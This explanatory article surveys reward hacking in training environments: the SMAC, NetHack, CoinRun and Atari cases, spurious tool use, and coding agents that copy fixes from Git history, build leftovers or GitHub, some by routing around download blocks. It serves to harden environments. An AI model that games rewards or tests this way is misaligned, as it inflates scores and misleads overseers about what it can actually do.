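### StarCraft II: letting the computer player fight

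SMAC also offers a simpler reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. This removes any incentive to farm shields, because only the result matters. But in the first experiments with this reward, the agents found a way to win without learning to fight.

Jakob Foerster, another of SMAC's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that the reward was rising and the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area where the software let them control their units. StarCraft II's built-in player, which was quite good at fighting, then took control of the units.

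An untrained team almost never wins by fighting, while the built-in player presumably wins a fair share of battles between equal armies. Leaving the area therefore replaced fighting, in much the same way as the shortcut with 45 successes against one.

This time the researchers corrected the environment by changing what happens at the boundary, so that the built-in player could no longer take over. They kept the reward for winning the same.

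In ordinary StarCraft II, an idle unit that comes under attack fights back without orders, so an agent could do nothing and leave the fighting to the unit. As a related precaution, Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the agents' units with copies that don't respond automatically, and left the enemy's units unchanged. The agents therefore have to learn something the game normally does for players. This suits a test of learning but makes SMAC a poor guide to the full game, which Samvelyan and colleagues accept because they did not intend SMAC as training for it.

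Shield farming is the easier of the two exploits to detect, because the agents' reward can rise without their winning more battles, and a researcher who plots both may notice the problem. Handing over control raises the win rate itself, so no score in the experiment would have revealed it. Foerster's team discovered it by watching the agents.

### NetHack: hallucinating the goal

In NetHack, a text-based game from 1987, the player explores a dungeon that the game generates anew each time. The NetHack Learning Environment turns the game into tasks for agents. One of the hardest is to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle and no reward before that. Before 2023, no method had made real progress on this task without recordings of human play.

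In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) added a second reward to the task's own. NetHack often describes events in short messages, such as "The door opens." The researchers showed pairs of these messages to the language model Llama 2 and asked which was the better sign of progress. They used its answers to train a program that gives a reward for each message, and their agent learned from both rewards together.

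The agent passed the Oracle test in about 30 percent of attempts according to Klissarov and colleagues, or 40 percent according to Dharna and colleagues. Yet it almost never left the first level of the dungeon. It had learned the following procedure:

1. It stays alive on the first level, often for thousands of turns, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate. Every monster now appears as some other character, and the appearance keeps changing.
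3. It finds another monster and stays near it without attacking, even if the monster attacks.
4. If it survives for long enough, the monster at some point looks like the Oracle.

The checker used the agent's observations to test whether a character next to the agent appeared to be the Oracle. The agent had found a way to make those observations false, which is the only condition under which this test fails.

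An agent trained on the task's reward alone never discovered this, nor did agents given several other kinds of exploration bonus. The procedure takes too many steps to find by chance. The messages that the language model favoured probably helped, since they included reports of killing monsters and the game's question about whether to eat a corpse. An agent with this extra reward fights better, lives longer and has a reason to eat what it kills. Klissarov and colleagues point out that neither reward leads to the trick on its own.

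They had also repaired a fault in the environment beforehand: the "eat" command did not work for most of the items an agent carries, so they added a way to eat one at random. This could have made eating more common, but the agent trained only on the task's reward presumably had the same command and still didn't find the trick.

To remove this shortcut, Klissarov and colleagues changed the test to count a success only when the agent is not hallucinating. The agent still found the real Oracle under this rule, but less often, so the earlier success rate had overstated its ability to explore the dungeon. A more general fix would be to check the character's true identity in the game's internal records, which would also cover any other way of making a monster look like the Oracle.

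### What it takes to call an environment free of shortcuts

The Oracle test always had this flaw, but earlier agents were not good enough to exploit it. Dharna and colleagues conclude that designers should never assume an environment is free of reward hacks, since a more capable search may find one that earlier methods missed. Klissarov and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. When they replaced the largest version of Llama 2 with either of two smaller ones, the agent passed the original Oracle test much less consistently. A designer who had tested only with the smaller versions would have had less reason to suspect a problem.

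Whether an agent exploits a flaw depends on more than its ability. Klissarov and colleagues also reworded their instructions to the language model with almost no change in meaning, for example by asking about "messages" instead of "descriptions" and telling the model to comment on its uncertainty. With these instructions, the agent learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the Oracle, as intended, although the flawed test was still in place. An agent that behaves as intended is therefore only weak evidence that its environment is sound, because it may just have happened to learn that behavior before it found the flaw.

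Longer training can also reveal a shortcut. In hide-and-seek, the ramp defence appeared after roughly 110 million games, and surfing, in which an agent rides a box, appeared after 380 million. Anyone who stopped training between those points would not have discovered surfing.

Watching a sample of rollouts gives only limited assurance for the same reason. If an agent uses a shortcut in 0.3 percent of rollouts, a designer who watches 1,000 of them still has about a one in twenty chance of never seeing it (0.997 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.05). Over a training run of a million rollouts, that rate means 3,000 uses of the shortcut, which may be enough for training to reinforce it and make it more frequent.

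Testing a simple strategy by hand has similar limits, because its failure doesn't rule out other simple strategies. Samvelyan and colleagues wrote a program that made the whole team attack the nearest enemy until it died, then the next nearest. It did poorly, and they took this as evidence that SMAC demands more complex behaviour. But *SMACv2* (2022) showed that agents could win a fair number of the battles with a policy that depends only on how much time has passed and ignores the enemy.

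A designer can therefore claim only that nobody found a shortcut in the rollouts they inspected. The designer would also need to specify which agents trained in the environment, for how long and with what rewards. The claim doesn't cover stronger agents or new training methods, so the designer has to inspect new rollouts when either is introduced.

### The walking robot and the height rule

Rules set in advance to prevent useless behaviour can also prevent solutions that work. For example, in a standard robotics simulation test, a roughly human-shaped robot has to move forward as fast as possible. Designers usually end the rollout as soon as the robot's torso drops below a certain height, assuming it has fallen over.

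The rule saves computing time and makes learning easier. In reinforcement learning, an action is credited with the reward that follows it during the rest of the rollout. Suppose a robot walks well for ten seconds, falls, and then thrashes about on the floor, losing points for wasted energy. Those losses count against the earlier good steps. If the rollout ends at the fall, training can reinforce the walking.

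Batra and colleagues removed the rule to see what else the robot could do. They used PPGA, a search method they introduced in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for one policy with a high reward, whereas PPGA collects many different fast ways of moving. It sorts them by the fraction of time each foot touches the ground, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

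Without the height rule, the search found a policy that came very close to moving the robot with both values at 0. The researchers had assumed this was impossible, since walking without feet seems to make no sense. The robot immediately dropped to the ground and drove itself forward with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air as if gliding. Dharna and colleagues compare this to an earlier search in which a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved quickly without putting its feet on the ground.

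With the height rule in place, training could never have produced the hip movement, because every attempt would have ended when the robot went down. The robot would have seemed unable to move without its feet, but only because the rule prevented the search from testing that kind of movement.

Gliding on the hips is a shortcut if the intended skill is walking upright, and the height rule rightly excludes it. But if the aim is to get a robot with damaged feet out of a building, gliding may be the solution the designer needs. A real robot might not manage it, since the movement depends on how the simulator treats friction between the hips and the floor. The designer can test that only if the search was allowed to find the movement.

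## Atari, CoinRun and tool use: varying the environment so that memory and coincidence stop paying

A simulator that works exactly as its designers meant can still offer a shortcut if something in it is the same every time. An agent can then earn the reward by repeating what worked before, or by following some feature that always accompanies the reward. Designers have to vary whatever stayed constant, because there is no object to remove or rule to correct.

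### A console without randomness

The Atari 2600, a games console from 1977, had no source of random numbers. Researchers train agents on dozens of its games through software called the Arcade Learning Environment, which originally had no randomness either. Each game always started in the same state, and the same button presses always led to the same result. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of presses, without learning to respond to what was on the screen.

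*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) uses a program called the Brute to show that an agent can score well on Atari games by memorising sequences of actions. The Brute stores its attempts as a tree, in which each branch is a sequence of actions and the screen images that followed. Because the game repeats exactly, the Brute needs only one try to learn what a branch is worth. It replays the best sequence found so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

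Their remedy, sticky actions, makes the console sometimes repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If the agent chooses action a at step t, the action that the game actually executes is

- a, with probability 1 − ς
- the action executed at step t − 1, with probability ς

Machado and colleagues set the stickiness, ς, to 0.25. If a memorised sequence depends on 20 button changes, each on an exact frame, the chance that all 20 take effect on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3 percent. An agent that reacts to the screen loses much less, because a new action takes effect a third of a frame late on average and the agent can adjust to the effects of the delay.

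The table shows average scores over the last 100 rollouts, after 50 million frames of training. DQN uses a neural network, and Sarsa is an older method, used here with hand-designed features.

| Game | Brute, exact | Brute, sticky | DQN, exact | DQN, sticky | Sarsa, exact | Sarsa, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 4,173 | 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 2,098 | 1,851 |
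| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 1,340 | 1,204 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 723 | 583 |

When the games repeated exactly, the Brute beat both learning methods, DQN and Sarsa, at Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it lost at least 62 percent of its score in every game and came last in all of them. DQN lost at most 11 percent and Sarsa at most 19 percent.

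Researchers had earlier tried making the agent wait for a random number of frames at the start of the game. This spoils a single memorised sequence, but the rest of the game still repeats exactly, and Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute continue to do well. Researchers had also tried replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. That can be too harsh in a game like Q\*bert, where one wrong jump takes the player off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent near the edge can release the controls early and will probably stop in time.

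### What the randomness costs

*Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software package for such experiments, found that sticky actions typically lower the scores of ordinary learning methods too. The better of its two methods still scored higher with sticky actions on, which is the package's default.

Sticky actions can lower an agent's score even if it hadn't been relying on memory. With sticky actions, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) still outperformed the human benchmark, but by less. Its developers suspect that much of the drop came from their training data. One part of the agent learns from records of which action it took, and sticky actions made some of those records wrong.

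Randomness harms some exploration methods far more. A common way to encourage exploration is to reward an agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict. Random events never become predictable, so they can distract such an agent indefinitely. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tested one of these methods, BYOL-Explore, on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore. With sticky actions and no reward except curiosity, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress in discovering rooms. A version modified to ignore inherently unpredictable events explored most of them.

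### Using the repetition first and removing it later

Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge can be hundreds of precise actions apart, so exploration is the main difficulty. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) argued that designers should exploit exact repetition in such cases. Engineers usually train robots in a simulator before using them in the real world. The finished policy must cope with randomness, but Ecoffet and colleagues see no principled reason to require randomness from the beginning of training.

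Their method has two phases. In the first, a program searches for a solution:

1. It shrinks each picture of the game to 11 by 8 grey squares and treats pictures that then look the same as one place.
2. It saves the state of the game at every new place.
3. It picks a saved place, restores the game to that moment and tries up to 100 random actions, saving any new places it reaches.

This search uses no neural network and produces a list of button presses, much like the Brute's. In the second phase, a neural network learns to play from the screen, with sticky actions and a random wait at the start. Training begins near the end of a successful sequence. Each time the network can score as well from the starting point as the original sequence did, the starting point moves back a little, until the network can play from the beginning.

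After 1.2 billion frames, 57 of 100 searches had completed the first level. The retrained policies scored 43,763 on average under random conditions, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier method and 34,900 for human experts. Retraining succeeded in only 40 percent of attempts when the network learned from one sequence, but in all five attempts when it learned from ten.

The search also found a shortcut unrelated to repetition, a bug that lets the player stay indefinitely in a treasure room where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. The highest-scoring sequence used the bug in 51 of the 57 successful searches. Ecoffet and colleagues filtered out those sequences before retraining.

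A later paper, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), added a version that runs with randomness throughout. The agent learns to play its way back to a promising place instead of restoring a saved game. On Montezuma's Revenge, this version averaged 97,728 points and policies from the two-phase method averaged 1,731,645, both with some hand-supplied knowledge of rooms and positions. The gap suggests that exact repetition is very useful for exploration, although the two versions differ in more than their randomness and the lower-scoring one was still improving when training stopped.

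Two-phase training can't make a solution reliable if it depends on luck. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of poker, where no sequence of actions guarantees two aces. Their scores are also hard to compare with those of most earlier methods, which had to deal with randomness from the start. Machado and colleagues wanted sticky actions in both training and testing. Both groups agree on using them in testing, which prevents a memorised list of presses from passing as skill.

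### Generated levels with the coin in one place

Sticky actions change when a button press takes effect but leave the game's map the same, so an agent can still memorise the map. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) cites maze experiments in which agents memorised particular levels despite sticky actions.

CoinRun is a simple game designed to measure how much agents memorise their training levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right, which provides the only reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on their training levels, and the difference was still noticeable with 16,000. Agents did best when nearly every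 rollout used a new level, about two million in all.

Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on only 500 levels and sometimes replaced the agents' actions with random ones. This improved performance on new levels more than any of the standard techniques against memorisation that they tested.

CoinRun's level generator varied the terrain, the obstacles and the monsters, but it always put the coin at the end. An agent could therefore collect the coin by running right and staying alive, without learning that the coin mattered. The coin's fixed position created this shortcut, so adding more levels of the same kind could not remove it.

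Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what agents learn from this layout. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout, but during training, running to the end also got the agent the coin.

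An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so a success rate alone can be misleading. In a similar test reported in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

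Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end, which had always stood beside the coin, by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right through it every time. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. So the agent's movements and its reward estimates depended on different coincidences, the rightward direction and the wall, rather than on the coin.

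### How much variety is enough

Langosco and colleagues trained more CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Moving it in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past it, and moving it in more levels reduced this further.

This is surprising because an agent could still ignore the coin and lose very little reward. If an agent that runs right catches a moved coin a little over half the time, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test, then moving the coin in 2 percent of levels reduces its reward by only about 1 percent of the total available.

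Shah and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin's position varied, but only within the last 20 percent of the level. These agents learned to collect the coin wherever it was. The designers needed to include only enough positions to separate the coin from the end of the level, not every position they cared about.

Other environments needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze, at first always placing the cheese in the upper right corner. They then placed it at random within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

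Varying one feature of an environment also leaves other coincidences in place. In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent couldn't use location as a shortcut. But the target was always both yellow and a line, so training didn't determine whether colour or shape was supposed to matter. When Langosco and colleagues gave the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

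The same problem can affect an agent trained on Atari with sticky actions, because sticky actions don't change how the game looks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) proposes testing for this by changing a game's colours or simplifying the game after training. An agent that had learned the game should do at least as well as before.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the total reward for each level is between 0 and 1, and the corner and the cheese are in different places in a share α of the levels. A policy that always goes to the corner is perfect in all the other levels, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. Training rarely finds a perfect policy. If it can stop at any policy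 whose average reward is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the one that ignores the cheese.

They propose choosing levels by regret, which is the best reward possible in a level minus the reward the agent gets. A second program looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so those levels become common in training even if they were rare at first. In the ideal case, the policy is guaranteed to be within ε of the best under the intended reward, on any mix of these levels it is later given. In their maze experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than training on random levels, though they still failed in some cases.

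The designers don't need to know in advance which coincidence the agent will follow, but the level generator must be able to produce levels where that coincidence fails, and the reward must be correct in those levels. The original CoinRun generator always put the coin at the end of the level, so no method of choosing among its levels would have helped.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to solve the problem without rewarding the agent in any level where the coin had been moved. Their company's proprietary method compared the training levels with 50 new ones and produced two candidate goals, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". A person chose the first, and the agent then trained towards it. Its success rate rose to 71.70 percent, which is better than 59.13 percent, but it still failed to reach the coin more than a quarter of the time.

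### A label that sets off a web search

Language models can learn from similar coincidences in the text of a task. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions using a web search tool and a Python interpreter. They trained it on 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python is useful. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

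In each training run, Yang and colleagues added an irrelevant cue to all the questions of one kind. The cues for factual questions included a line naming a made-up web index as the source, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these shows whether a question needs a search. After training, they gave the model mathematics problems with and without the cue and counted how often it searched.

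With the web-index line, the model searched on 40.1 percent of problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems it had not trained on. Without the line, it searched on 0.9 percent. On problems like those in training, it searched on 22.6 percent with the line and 2.7 percent without it. The other two cues had smaller but clear effects on GSM8K, but on problems like those in training, the instruction about answer tags increased searching slightly more than the web-index line did.

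Final-answer accuracy was a poor guide to this behaviour. With the web-index line, the model searched on two problems in five, yet its accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 84.4 to 83.0 percent. It could search, ignore the results, solve the problem and receive the same reward as if it had not searched. The instruction about answer tags lowered accuracy more, from 93.4 to 81.6 percent.

Attaching programming cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems did not make the model use Python much more on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how little the model improved at mathematics. Its accuracy there barely changed during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent. They suggest that the model can associate a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well.

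When the cues were swapped so that programming cues accompanied the factual questions, needless searches increased by at most 3.5 percentage points, even though these cues were just as strongly linked to search as the web-index line had been. The meaning of the cue therefore mattered too, probably because the model already associated words such as "web index" with searching. The evidence that competence plays a role is weaker, because the model learned only one of the two tasks. Each result also comes from a single training run of 30 steps.

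### Breaking the coincidence or changing the reward

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to weaken the coincidence by also adding the cue to some mathematics problems. The table shows the results for the instruction about answer tags. The left column gives the share of cued training questions that were factual, and the other columns show how much the cue increased searching, in percentage points.

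| Cued questions that were factual | Extra searches, problems like those in training | Extra searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely disappeared between 80 and 70 percent. The experiment used only one cue and one run at each level, so the exact threshold could easily differ in other settings.

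These exceptions had to be much more common than in CoinRun, where changing 2 percent of levels made a large difference. The tasks and agents differ in many ways, but the reward may partly explain this. An agent that runs past a moved coin loses the reward for that level, so each exception discourages the shortcut. A model that searches needlessly on a mathematics problem usually loses no reward, so an exception mostly just makes the coincidence less reliable.

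The second remedy was to make needless searches costly. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether a competent model could have answered the question without the tool. The total reward became

(1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary tool calls)

The penalty cut the reward for a correct answer to 0.5 after one needless search and to zero after two. Even when every factual question and no mathematics problem carried the cue during training, the model searched on at most 0.3 percent of mathematics problems when the cue was added to them. Its accuracy on cued GSM8K problems was about 92 percent, higher than after training without the penalty.

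Designers can break the coincidence without a judge, but they have to know which feature to vary, or vary a great many. Yang and colleagues knew the cue because they had added it. A penalty for needless calls doesn't require that knowledge, but it depends on the judge being right and adds a judgement for every tool call. A penalty also has no effect unless the agent shows the behaviour it penalises during training. In the original CoinRun, a penalty for running past the coin would have changed nothing, because the coin was always at the end and the agent never ran past it.

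The penalty's success is puzzling for a similar reason. The cue never appeared on a mathematics problem during training, so the judge could not have penalised the exact mistake that the test measured. The model may have learned to search only when a question requires it. Or the judge may have rejected so many searches on the factual questions that the model became less likely to search on any question. Yang and colleagues report the penalty's results only for mathematics problems, where both explanations predict the same behaviour. Factual questions that the model can't answer from memory would distinguish them, because a model that had learned the intended skill would still search.

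## Software repositories: deleting the answer before training

Unlike Yang and colleagues' model, which gained nothing from its needless web searches, a coding agent can gain a great deal by looking things up. Many of its training tasks come from fixes that programmers have already made and published. These tasks are convenient for designers because they come with a known solution and tests for it. But the solution is usually online, and often on the machine where the agent works, so the agent can earn the reward by copying it.

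### How a bug fix becomes a training task

A repository is a project's folder of code and a record of its changes. Most projects keep this record with Git, a program that stores a snapshot of the files, called a commit, each time a programmer saves a set of changes. Users report bugs in messages called issues. A programmer who fixes a bug submits the change as a pull request, often with new tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new.

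*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a Xiaomi paper on training language models, includes an example from pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. On Windows, pytest changed file paths to lower case and then failed to import a settings file. The agent gets pytest's code from before the fix and a description of the bug, and has to write its own fix.

Two sets of tests then determine whether the agent succeeded, as the research group Epoch AI explains for SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of this kind. "Fail-to-pass" tests failed because of the fault and should now pass, while "pass-to-pass" tests passed before and should still pass. The reward is typically 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

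Xiaomi runs these tests before and after applying the original repair, and repeats the check eight times to exclude tests with unstable results. If no issue describes the change well enough, a language model writes a description from the repair and is told to leave out details that would reveal the solution. *One to More, More to One* (2026) also rejects generated descriptions that name the affected files or contain code from the repair.

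An agent can pass the tests without fixing the fault. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write plausible but wrong repairs for 17,861 tasks that had passed a before-and-after check. A wrong repair earned full reward on 5,351 of the tasks, or 30 percent. When they strengthened the tests, agents appeared to master fewer of their training tasks but did better on tasks outside the training set. This is direct evidence that closing a shortcut can improve the intended skill.

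### Why the old version still contains the fix

To build the environment, a designer copies the repository and has Git restore the files to their state before the repair. This changes the files the agent sees first, but Git keeps the later commits, including the repair, in a hidden folder beside them. Git does this so that programmers can move between versions without losing any.

A designer has to deal with everything in the repository that can lead to a later commit. Branches and tags are names for particular commits, and a log records which commits each branch has pointed to. Even a commit that no name leads to stays in storage until Git deletes it.

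In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a shortcut they discovered at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Over one weekend, a model in training jumped 20 percent on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, to about 64 percent, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. It made no such jump on other benchmarks. The test environments still contained the repositories' later history, and the model had learned to search it for the solution.

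Incomplete cleaning can be hard to notice. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the software used to build one set of environments deleted later commits only from Python repositories. For other languages, it removed the link to the online repository but left the local history, so agents could use pull-request numbers in the task descriptions to find the repair. After the researchers deleted the later commits, none of the eight models scored higher than before, and one scored 8 percentage points lower.

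Zarov and colleagues found similar faults in several public collections of training tasks. Two, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, included the full repository history. In 519 of 2,698 tasks from a Xiaomi MiMo collection, the finished implementation was still on the main branch. Xiaomi's paper describes a cleaning procedure that should have removed it, so the audited tasks may come from a different release. SWE-smith's designers insert bugs into working code. They left each bug as an uncommitted change on top of the correct version, which the agent could restore.

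Deleting the history closes only one source of answers. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, sort shortcuts into four categories by where the agent gets the solution:

- **local Git history**, if it contains commits later than the starting version;
- **upstream sources**, such as the project's public repository, its later releases or discussions of the repair;
- **memory**, when the model reconstructs code that it saw in its training data;
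- **other sources**, such as newer copies of the code elsewhere on the machine.

### How much history to delete

Ludwig and colleagues let an agent read the starting commit and everything before it. Xiaomi's designers also delete only what came later. *One to More, More to One* describes keeping older tags as well, because some projects take their version number from them and would otherwise fail to build. The agent has the same history as the programmer who made the original repair, so it can still find out when a fault first appeared or why someone wrote a puzzling line.

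Older commits can contain the answer too. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages. An agent with access to the full history found a commit containing exactly the change it needed and copied it almost line for line. According to the paper, even an old commit may show how to fix a fault that has returned after an earlier repair, so the paper's usual environment replaces the history with a single commit. The coding-tool company Cursor does the same when it tests agents, and restores the original history for scoring.

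However, good engineers look up how colleagues have fixed the same fault before. If the intended skill is maintaining a real project, a designer who deletes the old commits to remove the shortcut also removes the agent's chance to practise part of that skill.

Some designers block Git itself. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disabled Git commands and hid the Git folder. Their agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, rose from 41.8 to 56.4 percent during training, so agents can evidently improve at repairing bugs without Git. But He and colleagues report no training run without these safeguards, so the gain doesn't show what effect the safeguards had.

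In *SWE-Master* (2026), the environment intercepted attempts to retrieve solutions and returned a warning. Lifting the restriction on Git after training slightly lowered the model's success rate. The paper attributes this drop to the model never having learned to exploit Git, which made its attempts less effective than ordinary problem-solving. The model may also have missed the chance to learn Git's legitimate uses, though these matter less on tasks that start with a description of the fault.

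*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes training agents on repository history instead of hiding it. Tasks could include both useful and misleading records, so researchers can see whether agents learn when to trust them. Designers would have to separate helpful history from the answer in every task, which is much more work than deleting all the history.

### Copies outside the history

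A finished solution can survive elsewhere on the machine, often because the designer had to build the project with the repair in place to confirm that the tests pass. That build can leave behind compiled files, logs and installed copies, and restoring the old source code doesn't remove them.

In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents in CodeWorld, an environment in which agents add whole features to existing projects. The agents sometimes recovered the finished code from build folders, package archives, caches and parallel copies of the source. In one early training run, they did this in 12.33 percent of all rollouts but in 42.84 percent of those that earned a reward, so training reinforced the copying.

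Agents rarely succeeded without the shortcut, as in the example where 45 successes used it and one did not. In a preliminary test, another model failed all eight attempts at about 83 percent of the CodeWorld tasks.

Zhang and colleagues deleted the version history that exposed fixes, along with build outputs, installed copies of the target project and parallel source folders. They also isolated the protected test files and restored them before scoring, so an agent could not earn the reward by weakening the tests.

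Deleting too much can break the task, because a project usually needs packages written by others to run. Xiaomi removes build logs, test output, leftover patches and compiled files that could reveal the solution, and also cleans caches outside the repository. It keeps the packages the project depends on so that the agent can rebuild the software without the internet. The agent can't install a newer version of the target project and compare it with the old one, as a working engineer could.

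For tasks from SWE-bench Verified, *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reduced the Git history to one commit and hid other copies of the project, caches, passwords and stray patches. As a final check, a program confirmed the starting version and the network block, and stopped the run if anything was wrong. The study left the original Git data in place for SWE-Bench Pro, however, so safeguards in one part of a study may not apply to another.

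### Blocking the internet and what it costs

An agent may still find the answer online after it has been deleted from the machine. After deleting the later history, Zarov and colleagues audited 66 sessions from OpenSWE and found that in 24 of them the agent had fetched the repository or the repair from GitHub, the site that hosts most public code. The average reward was 0.58 in those 24 sessions and 0.05 in the other 42, so the 24 accounted for about 87 percent of the total reward. In another collection, SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 perfect scores came from sessions with such downloads.

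Blocking one program or website leaves other routes open. He et al. saw agents download the source code with general download tools, the Python package installer and Python's own networking functions. Their environment now allows outgoing connections only to a list of approved services.

Blocking the internet completely is simplest, but many environments need it for part of their work. Adams and colleagues tried blocking GitHub and found that the software for setting up and scoring the tasks used it to install packages. Agents also have honest uses for GitHub, such as reading the source code of a package that the project depends on. Some tasks can't be done offline, including one that starts with a YouTube video.

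Honest and dishonest uses of web search are even harder to tell apart. In a graphics task, Poolside's agent found a small program called smallpt on its author's website. The program solved a similar problem and gave the agent ideas, but it was not the answer. Adams and colleagues point out that relating a new problem to solved ones is an important engineering skill. An agent can't practise it without web access.

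Zarov and colleagues used detailed rules to filter network requests instead of blocking them all. A separate server, outside the agent's control, checks each request and can allow or refuse it based on the site, the address within the site and the type of request. During setup, the rules are loose enough to download what the task needs. Before the agent's first action, the server closes all existing connections and switches to stricter rules. A refused request fails immediately with an explanation, so the agent isn't left waiting for a reply.

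The rules have to suit each task, because even an approved package service may supply the fix. The public Go package service, for instance, can deliver any later version of a project, and copies of the project under other owners' names contain the same code. Zarov and colleagues therefore block every address for the task's project and its known copies before allowing the rest of the service. This keeps most of the service usable, but someone has to find all of those addresses.

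### Answers the model remembers

A designer can't delete the answer from the model's memory. If the model read a project's later source code before this training began, it may be able to reproduce the repair from memory. Ludwig and colleagues count this as a shortcut only if the agent acts on the remembered code, for example by writing it into the project. The boundary is unclear in practice because an engineer who knows a project well also relies on memory.

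Researchers tested three models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual after deleting later commits and other solution files from the environments. Language models then judged from the record of each attempt whether a shortcut had helped the agent. Shortcuts helped in 44 to 79 percent of attempts with internet access, depending on the model, and in 24 to 34 percent without it. Memory probably explains much of the shortcut use that remained without internet access. The judges sometimes disagreed with human reviewers about whether a shortcut had succeeded.

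One way to keep agents from recalling answers or finding them online is to write new tasks. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks, shortcuts helped in only 6 to 17 percent of attempts with internet access. Without access, the figure fell to zero for two of the three models but rose from 17 to 24 percent for the third, so using original tasks does not fully prevent shortcuts.

Cursor prefers to test agents on private repositories. Fixes for these repositories are not online, so there is less need to block the internet, and agents can keep the tools they would use in real work. However, only designers with access to enough private code can do this.

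### One task from leaky to hardened

Xiaomi's paper reports that an agent working on the pytest fault installed a newer release of pytest and read the repaired code there. The measures described above could harden this task as follows:

1. **Build and test the task.** The designer restores the old code, installs the packages it needs and checks the tests with and without the published repair. At this point the agent could find the repair in later commits, in files left over from the check or online.
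2. **Delete the later history.** The designer removes the later commits and everything that leads to them, but keeps the older commits and tags. The agent still has the record that pytest's programmers had at the time.
3. **Remove other copies.** The designer deletes leftovers from the build and any newer copy of pytest. This needs care, because many projects use pytest to run their tests, so a copy may belong to the checker. The designer can move the checker's copy to a separate scoring environment.
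4. **Restrict the internet.** The environment allows the packages that pytest needs but refuses other releases of pytest, which closes the shortcut Xiaomi observed. If the rules also exclude general web access, the agent can't look up how Windows handles file paths.
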